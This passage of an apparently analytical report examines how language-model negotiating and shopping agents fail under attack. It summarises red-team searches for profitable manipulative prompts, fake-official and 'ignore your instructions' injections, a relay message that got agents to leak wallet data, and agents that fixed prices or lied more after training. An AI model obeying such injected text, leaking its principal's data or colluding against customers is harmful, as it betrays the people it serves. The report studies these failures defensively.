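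A related measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It suits a buyer that needs the agent to lapse only once. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) uses it to score attacks on customer-service agents, where an attack succeeds if the agent breaks its policy. The researchers run each attack four times and estimate pass@k from the results. If one of the four runs succeeds, the estimate is 25 per cent for one attempt and 50 per cent for two.

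Current models show large differences between the two measures. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund:

| Model | Average success rate | Succeeded in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

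Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 differ by 9 percentage points in average success rate but by 30 points in the share of tasks they completed on every attempt. Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half the tasks in all 20 attempts. If it had the same 66.5 per cent chance of success on every task, it would have done so on only about 0.03 per cent of them, so its failures must be concentrated on certain tasks. The simulated users in these tests were cooperative, but a hostile counterparty could look for the tasks on which an agent is least reliable and return to them.

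Small tests can miss a rare weakness. A shop that tests its agent in 100 sessions has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no losing deals even if the true rate is 0.5 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.5 per cent, it needs 598 independent sessions without a losing deal. A buyer would need the same number of sessions for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one losing deal from an agent with that rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to estimate such risks from far fewer queries than a system will receive in use.

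### Caps, records and price floors

A shop could limit each buyer to ten sessions. If 0.5 per cent of sessions end in a losing deal, this would reduce one buyer's chance of getting one to about 5 per cent. The limit works only if the shop can recognise buyers who open new accounts. It also does not reduce the shop's total risk if many buyers each make a few attempts.

If the shop links sessions, its agent can see that a buyer has asked for 2 dollars in forty earlier sessions and end the next one immediately. However, the agent then reads the record of those sessions, and a buyer could try to fill it with misleading claims. Ordinary software that counts refusals would avoid that problem.

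A price floor in code is the most direct protection against losing deals. Fan and colleagues use one because a supplier run entirely by a language model remains "persuadable", so an eloquent buyer might talk it into selling below its limit. In their system, programmed rules set every price, as in TERMS-Bench, and the software rejects any acceptance that doesn't match the current quote. A similar check in the coffee market would prevent all sales below 4 dollars, however many sessions the buyer opened, but it would also need to count any free goods or refunds the agent promised.

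A floor would not stop a buyer from choosing the best of many acceptable prices. Suppose the shop's office-chair agent ends its sessions at prices spread evenly between 50 and 70 dollars, well above the shop's reservation price of 40. A buyer with one session pays 60 dollars on average. If the buyer can compare n sessions before committing, the lowest price averages

50 + 20/(n + 1).

The buyer pays 54 dollars with four sessions and 51 with nineteen. This saves the buyer 9 dollars without finding a losing deal, and most of the saving comes from the first few sessions. The shop could prevent this by fixing one price for each product each day and leaving only the wording to the model, but it could then no longer charge more to buyers who would pay more.

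## Optimised counterparties: search and training against a fixed agent

An optimised counterparty learns from its results, so a mistake that an agent almost never makes in ordinary bargaining can become one it makes in most sessions. A buyer that only reopens sessions until the agent makes a mistake has to wait just as long for the next one.

### A search guided by profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, searched for the most profitable prompts against six language models. (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does.) They kept each target agent's model and instructions fixed. The counterparty always ran on GPT-5.2, whichever model it faced.

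The search starts from an ordinary prompt that gives GPT-5.2 the rules and its private figures and tells it to maximise its own payoff. The software then writes three variants of each prompt in its pool, plays several sessions with each variant, ranks the variants by average profit and keeps the best four. It repeats this five times and returns the most profitable prompt.

Wang and colleagues adapted Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method for finding prompts that make models break their safety rules. Their version scores each attempt by profit, so it does not need the second language model that the original uses as a judge. The search has no instruction to lie or threaten. It also needs no access to the target's instructions or weights, because any buyer or seller can see its own profit.

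Afterwards, the counterparty played 20 new sessions with the ordinary prompt and 20 with the winning prompt, all against the same target. The ordinary prompt served as an unoptimised control, and the comparison didn't reuse the sessions that selected the winner. But it tested only one winning prompt per target. A second search might have found a better or worse one, and the 20 sessions cannot measure how much results vary between searches.

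Sessions lasted at most ten turns, or five rounds, since each turn belongs to one player. Any prolonged effort by the counterparty therefore took place in preparation, before the bargaining began.

### Dividing 100 units

In the first game, two players divide 100 units, and each has a cost of 30 if they agree. Without an agreement, both get zero. A player's surplus is its share minus 30, so an even split gives each player a surplus of 20. If they agree, the two surpluses add up to 40 (100 − 30 − 30) however the units are split.

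If the counterparty's surplus is above 40, the target's must be negative. With a split of 95 to 5, for example, the counterparty gains 65 and the target loses 25.

A session without a deal adds zero to both sides' totals, so a counterparty averaging more than 40 must have obtained some losing deals, but an average below 40 doesn't rule them out.

| Target agent | Counterparty's average surplus, ordinary prompt | Counterparty's average surplus, optimised prompt | Target's average surplus, optimised prompt | Sum of the last two |
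|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 40 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 40 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 40 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 26 |

(The targets' own figures come from a later test in the same paper, which tried out a defence.)

Every target ended close to an even split with the ordinary prompt, but GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 units out of 100 in all 20 sessions with the optimised prompt.

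The paper also gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for each gain, but the intervals seem to be for the counterparty's average after the search. For GPT-5.2, the gain is 18.85 and the interval runs from 25.28 to 52.92, which excludes the gain. The interval's midpoint is 39.10, which is the average after the search. An interval of the same width around the gain would run from about 5 to 33, so the gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The results for the other three games have the same problem.

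GPT-5.2's average loss was over five times Kimi-K2's, even though the counterparty gained the least surplus against GPT-5.2. If both sets of figures cover the same 20 sessions, GPT-5.2 must have made 13 deals, because the combined surplus averages 26 per session, or 520 in total, and each deal adds 40. The counterparty would then have gained about 60 per deal and GPT-5.2 would have lost about 20. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of deals, so this is an inference. The width of the interval for the counterparty's surplus supports it, because 13 sessions worth 60 and seven worth nothing would produce almost exactly that spread.

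On this reading, GPT-5.2 reached no deal in about a third of its sessions and settled for about 10 units out of 100 in the rest. Kimi-K2 reached a deal every time but lost a little on average.

In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, GPT-5.2 made no losing deals in 240 sessions against a copy of itself. The tasks and prompts differ, but avoiding losing deals against ordinary counterparties evidently doesn't guarantee much against an optimised one. Huang and colleagues generated strategies in bulk without any such search, and these led to losing deals in only 0.5 per cent of GPT-5's sessions, though again in a different game.

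Wang and colleagues gave their targets short prompts containing the rules, the private figure, the required format and an instruction to maximise their own payoff. The prompts did not include a procedure for checking an offer against the agent's limit, such as the one Bergemann and colleagues use. Better instructions might have prevented some of the losses.

### A sale, a shared project and an auction

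The second game is the sale of a day's use of an H100, a chip for AI computing. The seller's cost is 40 dollars and the buyer's value is 80, the same figures as for the office chair. In the published examples, the counterparty is the buyer.

| Target agent | Sale | Shared project | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.10 → 60.26 | 14.50 → 70.00 | 12.20 → 29.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.65 → 48.75 | 21.00 → 45.50 | 14.49 → 20.49 |
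| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.55 → 48.50 | 17.25 → 39.00 | 6.80 → 24.05 |
| GLM-4.6 | 24.80 → 45.25 | 16.00 → 37.75 | 9.15 → 27.60 |
| Kimi-K2 | 19.68 → 40.50 | 19.75 → 30.00 | 4.45 → 27.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 16.50 → 31.30 | 7.62 → 16.80 |

The table gives the counterparty's average surplus before and after the search. In the sale, this surplus exceeded 40 dollars against five of the six targets. If GPT-OSS-120B closed every deal, it sold an item that cost it 40 dollars for an average of just under 20 dollars.

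GPT-5.2 resisted better as a seller than when dividing 100 units. It probably made a deal in every session, at an average price of 43.25 dollars, because its interval is narrower than it would be with even one session without a deal. At that price, the seller keeps 3.25 dollars of a 40-dollar surplus, and a price floor at cost would have done little to improve the seller's result.

Each player values the shared project at 70, and both get their money back unless they contribute at least 100 between them. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the optimised counterparty earned 70 in every session, so it contributed nothing and the target paid at least 100 for a project worth 70 to it.

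The auction is different because the losing bidder pays nothing. Each bidder values the item at 30 and submits one sealed bid after some conversation. The counterparty's average surplus against GPT-OSS-120B was 29.15, which means it usually won with a bid of about 1. The target lost no money in those auctions, so the harm was limited to the gain it could have made by winning.

### What the winning counterparties wrote

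Wang and colleagues grouped the optimised counterparty's messages by similar wording, which gave 21 groups across the four games, and had a language model name each group.

Some of the tactics are familiar from haggling. The counterparty opens with an extreme price, mentions a rival supplier whose offer is about to expire, asks the agent for its lowest acceptable price, or presents a short list of options that all favour itself. In one group of tactics, the counterparty proposes an even split.

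In other groups, the counterparty misrepresents the situation. It poses as an auditor, a marketplace official or the software that runs the session. It claims that further bargaining will lower the target's score or bring a penalty. In the division game, it might claim that the display has swapped the two players' shares, which would make a terrible offer look generous.

Wang and colleagues write that the counterparty did not primarily rely on prompt injection. This is hard to accept without further evidence, because six of their 21 examples explicitly tell the target to ignore or override part of its earlier instructions or pricing strategy. The paper doesn't report how often the counterparty used each tactic or how much each earned, so we cannot tell how much of the loss came from persuasion and how much from false instructions.

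A shop could defend its agent by training it to treat every message from a buyer as untrusted. This should help against fake system notices, but it would help less against a low offer with a short deadline, since buyers may legitimately make such an offer.

Some of the false claims are also particularly suited to a laboratory, where a model may well find it plausible that someone is scoring it. An agent in a real shop might dismiss a message about test scores but believe one about the marketplace's pricing rules.

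### Turning recorded losses into rules

Wang and colleagues then used transcripts of the worst sessions to improve the targets. They selected sessions where the target had a negative surplus in three of the games, and sessions where the counterparty earned at least 25 in the auction. They gave these transcripts to the target's own model, which summarised its recurring mistakes as a short list of general rules. They added the rules to the start of the target's prompt and left its weights unchanged.

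Against the same optimised counterparty, all six targets now earned a positive average surplus when dividing 100 units. GPT-OSS-120B rose from −25 to 7, and GPT-5.2 from −13.10 to 9.30. MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest average afterwards, at 1.55. Average surpluses also became positive in the sale and the shared project, and the counterparty no longer earned 25 or more in any auction.

These averages are still well below the 20 units an even split would give. An agent that refused everything would average zero, so the rules may have worked partly by making the agents refuse more often. The averages alone don't show how much of the improvement came from refusals and how much from better terms.

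The larger limitation is that the counterparty did not adapt to the hardened agent. Its prompt came from a search against the unprotected agent, and the agent's rules came from losses to that same prompt. A real counterparty whose profits disappeared could search again. Wang and colleagues report, in one sentence and without figures, preliminary evidence that the hardened agents do well against re-optimised counterparties in most settings. In a minority of cases, the agents needed further rounds of attack and repair.

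The hardening tests also use only hostile counterparties. Rules that make an agent suspicious could cost a shop good sales to honest buyers with little money, so a shop should replay some ordinary sessions with the rules in place before adopting them.

### Training the weights

A counterparty can also change its model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a model plays many sessions, and the training software adjusts the weights to make choices that led to a higher reward more likely. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, researchers at the University of Edinburgh trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as either the buyer or the seller against an untrained copy with fixed weights.

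In each round, both sides named a price simultaneously. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The reward was the trained side's share of the surplus, or zero if four rounds passed without a deal. During training, the trained side had access to both reservation prices, while its opponent had only a range for the trained side's.

Models without this training had made poor use of such knowledge. The researchers tested five of them, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each against a copy of itself. The side that knew both limits got only 28 to 42 per cent of the surplus, although theory predicts it should get most. The better-informed side tended to concede towards the other side's extreme opening price.

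Training reversed this. A trained buyer lowered the average deal price by about 45 per cent of the surplus, which would be 18 dollars on the office chair. For sellers, the result depended more on the training algorithm:

| Change after training the seller | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Deal price, as a share of the surplus | +35 points | +47 points |
| Sessions with a deal | −13 points | −28 points |
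| Seller's average gain, as a share of the surplus | +31 points | +18 points |
| Buyer's average gain, as a share of the surplus | −51 points | −66 points |

CISPO places looser limits than GRPO on how far a single update can change the model. The seller trained with CISPO pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's reservation price. For the chair, that would be a price of 81 dollars when the buyer's limit is 80. But this seller lost so many deals that it gained less from training than the less aggressive GRPO seller.

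Both sellers depended on knowing the buyer's limit. When neither side knew the other's limit, prices in completed deals rose by nearly half the surplus, but so many sessions failed that both sellers earned less than before training. A real seller seldom knows a buyer's limit, so it would have to train under that uncertainty or first get the buyer to reveal the limit.

GPT-5.2 also rated the agents' honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 0 means outright lies about one's limit, and 4 means helping the other side even at one's own expense. Training lowered the buyer's honesty by about 0.35 points and the seller's by 0.44 with GRPO and 0.72 with CISPO, although the reward depended only on profit. The untrained buyer's credulity rose by 0.46 when it faced the GRPO seller and hardly changed when it faced the CISPO seller. Since this buyer's weights were fixed, any change must have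 come from what it read during the session or from how GPT-5.2 rated it.

These ratings may partly reflect prices rather than words. In one published comparison, an agent writes almost the same bland messages before and after training, and only its prices change. The judge still gave the trained seller a 0 for honesty. The judge had access to both sides' limits, so it may have treated calling a very high price "fair" as a lie. If so, some of the measured drop in honesty reflects harder bargaining.

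In that comparison, the same trained weights played both roles, and practice against an aggressive copy of itself did not make the buyer resistant. The buyer paid 6.50 dollars for salt it could have bought elsewhere for 6.17. After this training, the model favoured the seller and closed fewer deals. In the conditions where one side knew more than the other, the two sides' combined gains fell by 4 to 14 per cent of the surplus.

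### Preparation against repetition

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, a customer-service study by IBM researchers, compares preparation with plain repetition more directly than any of the bargaining studies do. The researchers used 20 requests that an airline's policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify. A simulated customer had up to 30 turns to get the airline's agent to grant the request, and the researchers ran each request four times. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played both roles.

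Naive customers, which used no special strategy, succeeded in 34 of 80 runs (42.5 per cent). Customers that kept insisting succeeded in 38 of 80 (47.5 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Customers that followed a plan from CRAFT, a system that studies the policy and prepares a strategy in advance, succeeded in 70 per cent of runs.

When the researchers removed the component that writes the main strategy, the success rate fell to 46.6 per cent, about the same as for insistence. Without the component that analyses the policy, it was 55 per cent. Preparation therefore seems to have added much more than repetition, although some of the advantage came from knowing the policy.

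Persistence helped some of the planned customers. A false claim that failed at first often succeeded when the customer raised it again later. But once the agent recognised the customer's intention or firmly refused, the attempt usually failed. This suggests that returning to a prepared story works better than repeating a demand, though the researchers did not test the two separately.

CRAFT is a planned counterparty rather than an optimised one, because it does not learn from earlier results. It still benefits from extra attempts. With four tries per request, planned customers succeeded at least once on 85 per cent of requests and insistent ones on 65 per cent.

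The researchers also tried repeating the policy to the agent before each reply, which worked best when they included only the relevant parts. Even with that defence, planned customers' average success rate across five target models passed 80 per cent by the fourth attempt.

### Do exploits work on other agents?

A search against one agent would be far more useful if the winning messages also worked on other agents. Wang and colleagues tested each optimised prompt only on the target it was developed for. Testing each of the six prompts from one game on the other five targets, with 20 sessions per pair, would take just 600 sessions. Tactics such as impersonating an official recurred across all four games, which suggests that some of them are general but doesn't show that the same wording would work elsewhere.

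The airline experiment is some evidence of broader weaknesses. With GPT-4o as the customer, CRAFT succeeded in between 54 and 80 per cent of runs against five different models, without a search against any of them. The rule the agent had to follow affected the success rate more than the choice of model did. In a shop where the agent only had to verify a customer's identity before acting, the same set-up succeeded in 2.5 per cent of runs against GPT-4o and 32 per cent against Qwen2.5-70B. All five are older models, so the figures are also a poor guide to current agents.

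Ordinary bargaining skill seems to transfer well. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer against a seller, both running on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. They trained on 802 real products and kept another 128 for testing. The reward was the buyer's share of the surplus, with a penalty for exceeding its budget.

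At first, the buyer opened close to its budget. During the first 12 updates, it learned to open very low. Sessions then often ended in deadlock, until the buyer learned to close deals while still opening low. Liu and colleagues attribute this recovery to better persuasion. The trained buyer also did well against stronger sellers it had not trained against.

The software intercepted any response in which the seller broke its cost limit. The buyer therefore could not learn to make the seller sell at a loss, and instead learned to get better prices within that limit. A low opening followed by well-timed concessions can work on many sellers, but a false claim about how the software displays prices may work only on a model that believes it.

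Bergemann and colleagues also found that some learned behaviour transfers to unfamiliar opponents. They first trained small Qwen3 models to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning against one fixed opponent then restored many of the deals but lowered the models' share somewhat. After the imitation stage, the models' share varied less between cheap and expensive items, and this held against unfamiliar opponents. Bergemann and colleagues recommend that future work train models against a variety of opponents.

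There is fair evidence that general bargaining skill transfers, but hardly any on whether the messages that lead agents into unprofitable deals also transfer. A buyer with such a message would have to try it on each new shop to find out whether it works there.

### What a search would cost

Wang and colleagues' search tries at most 60 prompts, with up to 12 variants in each of five steps. They don't report how many sessions each variant played. At ten sessions per variant, the total would be up to 600.

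At the earlier estimate of 0.6 cents for a five-round session, the buyer would pay 3.60 dollars for its side of the search, but real costs can be far higher. The Edinburgh researchers spent roughly 1,000 dollars on 1,280 sessions between commercial models, including the judge's ratings. That is less than 80 cents per session, or about 40 cents for each side. At that rate, the buyer's side of the search would cost about 240 dollars.

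Against GPT-5.2 in the sale, the search raised the buyer's average surplus by 18.90 dollars. If it did the same for office chairs, the buyer would recover a search cost of 240 dollars after 13 purchases. A firm that furnishes offices could easily afford this, but someone buying one chair could justify the search only if it cost as little as the lower estimate.

The trial sessions may be harder to get than the money. A shop is likely to notice 600 negotiations with the same buyer. If it limited each account to ten sessions, the buyer would have to open new accounts to try all 12 variants in a single step even once.

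Training weights takes many more sessions. The Edinburgh set-up used 1,024 for each update, and one training run took up to 24 hours on eight graphics processors. At an assumed 3 dollars per processor-hour, a run would cost up to 576 dollars. Many firms could afford that, but few shops would allow an outsider a thousand sessions before the first update.

A buyer would probably rehearse in private instead. It could run the model it thinks the shop uses, guess the instructions and search for exploits for as long as it likes. Whether those exploits would work on the real agent depends on how well they transfer between instructions and between models, and none of these studies measures that for losing deals.

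The shop has an advantage because it can run the same search on its actual agent. For a few hundred dollars at most, it could look for losing deals before opening, add rules or a price floor, and search again.

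## Simulated marketplaces with many agents

The office-chair example has so far treated the two reservation prices as fixed, but in a marketplace they depend on who else is trading. If a second buyer offers the shop 55 dollars, the shop should refuse anything lower from the first buyer, so its reservation price rises from 40 to 55 dollars for as long as the second offer stands. During that time, a purchasing program's offer of 50 dollars is not worth accepting, however often the program repeats it.

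To benefit from the second buyer, the shop's agent has to find it, wait for its offer, remember that offer and judge whether the buyer will pay. Search tools and customer ratings help, but an agent can use them badly and a dishonest trader can manipulate them. Simulated marketplaces test all these steps together, which makes it harder to tell which step caused a bad deal.

### From search to payment

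*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulation with two kinds of language-model agent. Assistant agents shop for consumers, and service agents respond on behalf of businesses. The assistant agent is the target agent here, and the businesses are its counterparties.

An assistant agent might have to find a restaurant that serves crispy flautas and has outdoor seating and live music. It searches a directory, reads the names and descriptions of the results, and writes to the businesses it chooses. A business can reply in ordinary text or send an order proposal that lists items, quantities and prices. The assistant agent accepts a proposal by paying for it. Businesses cannot search for customers, so they wait for one to write to them.

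The researchers generated artificial data for two markets, Mexican restaurants and contractors. The smaller version of each had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price and V is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity, and 0 if anything is missing. Suppose the items cost 20 dollars on average, so V is 40. Paying 18 dollars at a suitable restaurant gains the customer 22 dollars. Paying 18 at a restaurant without live music loses 18, which makes it a losing deal despite the low price. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases.

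With this formula, choosing an unsuitable business over a suitable one at the same price lowers welfare by 40 dollars, while talking a restaurant down by 2 dollars raises it by only 2. The welfare figures therefore mostly reflect how well agents search and ask questions rather than how firmly they bargain.

### Too many search results

Bansal and colleagues ran each model five times and compared it with simple rules for choosing a business. With keyword search, six commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) beat two of these rules. One rule picked at random among businesses with the right items, and the other picked the cheapest of those businesses without checking amenities.

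When the software instead gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly reached the highest possible welfare. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, also did well with this help but much worse with the ordinary search. Another open model, Qwen3-14B, did badly either way. It sometimes stopped before paying or bought from several businesses without clear criteria.

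Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the restaurant search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still wrote to only a few businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them but did no better.

Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons why the additional sellers harmed the customer, even though those sellers did not push or repeat anything. Conversations with unsuitable businesses fill the transcript, and they make it more likely that an early proposal will be poor. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

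### Manipulation in a single description

A separate test examined whether a dishonest business could win more customers. The business used either an honest description or one of five manipulative ones, which contained fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, a simple prompt injection, or a stronger injection written as an emergency alert. The alert claimed that the authorities had closed one rival over an *E. coli* outbreak and were investigating the others for fraud.

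Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to any of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, and the manipulative business usually received an average of less than one payment out of a possible three, except when the strong injection raised Gemini's average to 1.6 in the restaurant market. Prompt injection often diverted every payment from GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Fake awards and reviews also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

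Each manipulation was one fixed text among the agent's search results, which the business did not repeat after a refusal or adapt to the agent's reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these claims in a description, but it might respond differently to a business that kept writing back. The test also did not include messages optimised against the target agent. Such messages worked on every model in Wang and colleagues' division game, including GPT-5.2.

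The researchers counted payments but did not measure prices. A customer could have paid the manipulative restaurant a reasonable price, so the results measure diverted sales more than lost surplus.

Huang and colleagues later reduced this marketplace to one buyer and one seller for their coffee-bean sessions, removing the option to go elsewhere.

### The first offer usually wins

The largest bias in the simulation was towards the first proposal to arrive. When three businesses competed, agents accepted the first proposal in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and almost never accepted the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time.

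Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality, but that range does not fit every model. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a 4.5-fold advantage.

The evidence also does not fully support the comparison with quality. In a related test of position in the search results, the three businesses were identical. If they were also identical in the test of proposals, an agent lost nothing by accepting the first proposal, although it took a risk because it could not know what the other businesses would offer. The experiment does not measure how much quality an agent would give up by not waiting. A more direct test would have the slowest business offer the best price and widen the price gap until the agents waited for that offer.

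Suppose a buyer's agent asks three shops for an office chair, and each shop's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 70 dollars. The lowest of the three offers averages 55 dollars. If speed is unrelated to price, the first offer to arrive averages 60, so a buyer who takes it pays 5 dollars more on average. But a shop that knows it will answer first has little reason to compete on price, and might ask for close to the buyer's limit of 80.

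The fastest seller's proposal enters the transcript before there are any others to compare it with. This advantage is the clearest experimental sign that speed can matter in a market.

Ordinary software could remove most of this advantage by holding all proposals for a minute and then showing them together. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among identical businesses in a list of search results, so they might also compare simultaneous offers fairly. Some small models would need further help, since Qwen3-4B chose the third business on the list 57.1 per cent of the time for restaurants and 66.7 per cent for contractors.

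### One message, more than a hundred model calls

Microsoft's *Red-teaming a network of agents* describes tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents exchanged messages, posted in forums and traded goods. Each agent represented a person, and a timer activated it every few minutes. The tests measured leaks of private information rather than bargaining, but they give some idea of how much activity one sender can cause.

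In one test, the attacker sent one agent a single message framed as a relay game. The instructions were to look up its principal's private wallet data, send the data back, choose another agent and pass on the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The relay used more than 100 model calls, which the platform charged to the victims' principals.

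Microsoft originally reported that malicious messages had spread through a chain of six agents on a platform with more than 100. Huang and colleagues later wrote that the messages had spread through more than 100 agents.

The agents repeated the message themselves, so the attacker did not have to keep sending it. A buyer could try something similar with a shop that uses separate agents for sales, stock and refunds, each of which might forward a request to the next. The shop would then pay for most of the work. Microsoft recommends limiting how often agents can forward a message, which would contain the cost.

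Another test used three fake accounts with official-sounding names. Each told the target agent about the same invented audit and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. One agent received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with details of five private conversations. Other agents refused, and one said that several accounts making the same claim did not prove their authority.

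This tactic could easily carry over to prices. Three accounts could each tell a shop that office chairs now sell for 35 dollars, so a shop that checked one account's claim with the other two would hear the same figure. Unlike repetition by one buyer, three reports would be better evidence than one if they were independent, and the shop would be wrong to assume that they were.

### Sellers that undercut each other

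Sellers can also come under pressure without receiving a message. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a market where five firms sell the same product for up to 365 days. A language model runs each firm, sees some competitors' recent prices, and decides each day what to charge and how much stock to buy. Simple programmed consumers compare a few firms and buy from the cheapest.

Each unit costs a firm 1 dollar, and each firm also pays 2 dollars a day in overheads. A firm starts with 500 dollars and leaves the market when its cash falls below zero. With consumers comparing three firms each, the results were:

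| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

Gemini firms cut their prices below cost until most of them failed, and the survivor then charged high prices. GPT-5.4 firms behaved similarly. Firms running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled at a stable price without any special instructions. The researchers ran each setting only three times, so each percentage covers 15 firms.

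They then instructed some of the firms to keep their prices above unit cost and put long-term stability ahead of short-term profit. With three such firms and consumers who looked at only one firm each, bankruptcy rates fell to between 13 and 20 per cent. When consumers compared all five firms, the bankruptcy rate was above 65 per cent with every model, even if all five had the instruction.

A price floor at unit cost stops an agent from losing money on individual sales but does not guarantee that the business survives. If a firm sells ten units a day, it has to charge at least 1.20 dollars to cover its overheads as well as its unit costs. At 1.05 dollars, each sale leaves it better off than no sale, but the firm still runs out of money.

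*Market-Bench* (2026) simulated a market in which 20 agents bought inventory and competed for customers. A small group kept increasing its capital while most struggled to break even. The experiment covered only one market set-up and six time steps, but like *Agent Bazaar*, it suggests that an agent can fail in a competitive market without meeting a manipulative counterparty.

### Sellers that stop competing

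In other experiments, sellers kept prices up together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a pricing game, known as a Bertrand game, with three to eight sellers who all have the same wholesale cost of 10. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, so economists would normally expect competition in a single round to push the price down to cost.

When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, although each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the sellers still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but competition would also be expected to produce matching prices if they were close to cost. The published account does not give the price level, so the evidence of collusion is much stronger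 for the sellers that discussed a minimum price.

A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes similar agreements among models from several companies. The agents enforced price floors and took turns at profitable trades without any prompt suggesting it. On the post's illegality score, 75 per cent of games with Grok 4 reached 7 or more, compared with 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning. The models date from 2025, and the rates depend on how reliable the scoring was.

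If five shops undercut one another, the buyer's agent can refuse a high price and try the next shop. If all five collude to charge 75 dollars for a chair, the buyer has no more bargaining power than with a single shop.

The two sets of results may be more consistent than they look. The Claude firms in *Agent Bazaar* avoided bankruptcy while charging nearly twice their unit cost. Karten and colleagues treat that as a healthy market, but a customer might suspect that the firms had stopped competing. Part of the margin covered overheads, so the price alone isn't enough to tell which description is better.

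### Ratings and disposable identities

Customer ratings can warn an agent about a dishonest counterparty, as long as the counterparty can't easily start again under a new name. Karten and colleagues tested this in a second market, where twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 time steps. One deceptive principal controlled up to nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. When an identity's rating fell below 0.3, the principal replaced it with a new one rated 0.8.

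In the simulation, a car in poor condition is worth 5,000 dollars and one in mint condition sells for at least 42,500. A buyer who pays the mint price for a poor car therefore loses at least 37,500 dollars. Buyers running on three commercial models avoided most of the fraud. The deceptive principal received less than 5 per cent of the market's revenue when it controlled three sellers and 10 to 17 per cent when it controlled nine.

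But the buyers also made fewer purchases, and their bids fell from about ten per time step to six. They did not use the ratings consistently, although honest sellers had nearly perfect scores and fraudulent sellers' scores dropped to between 0.4 and 0.5. When the principal controlled six sellers and Gemini 3 Flash ran the buyers, instructions to check prices, ratings and patterns across listings reduced the fraudulent sellers' share of revenue by about 30 per cent, while the number of purchases hardly changed.

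Dishonest traders can also attack the ratings of honest ones. On Microsoft's platform, an attacker got one agent to post a false warning about another and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some with invented evidence. Anthropic notes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to." A buyer pressing a shop may open a new account every hour, so a bad reputation would harm it less than it would harm the shop.

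### Warranties that make lying expensive

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested a different form of protection. In their simulation, TruthMarketTwin, a seller chooses the true quality of a product and the quality it advertises. Buyers see the advertised quality and the seller's ratings, and discover the true quality after paying. GPT-4o plays both buyers and sellers, and the platform sets every price, so the agents cannot haggle.

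An honest seller earns 4 dollars on a high-quality product and 1 dollar on a low-quality one. A seller that sells a low-quality product as high-quality earns 6 dollars, and the buyer loses 4. With ratings alone, lying is the most profitable choice on any single sale.

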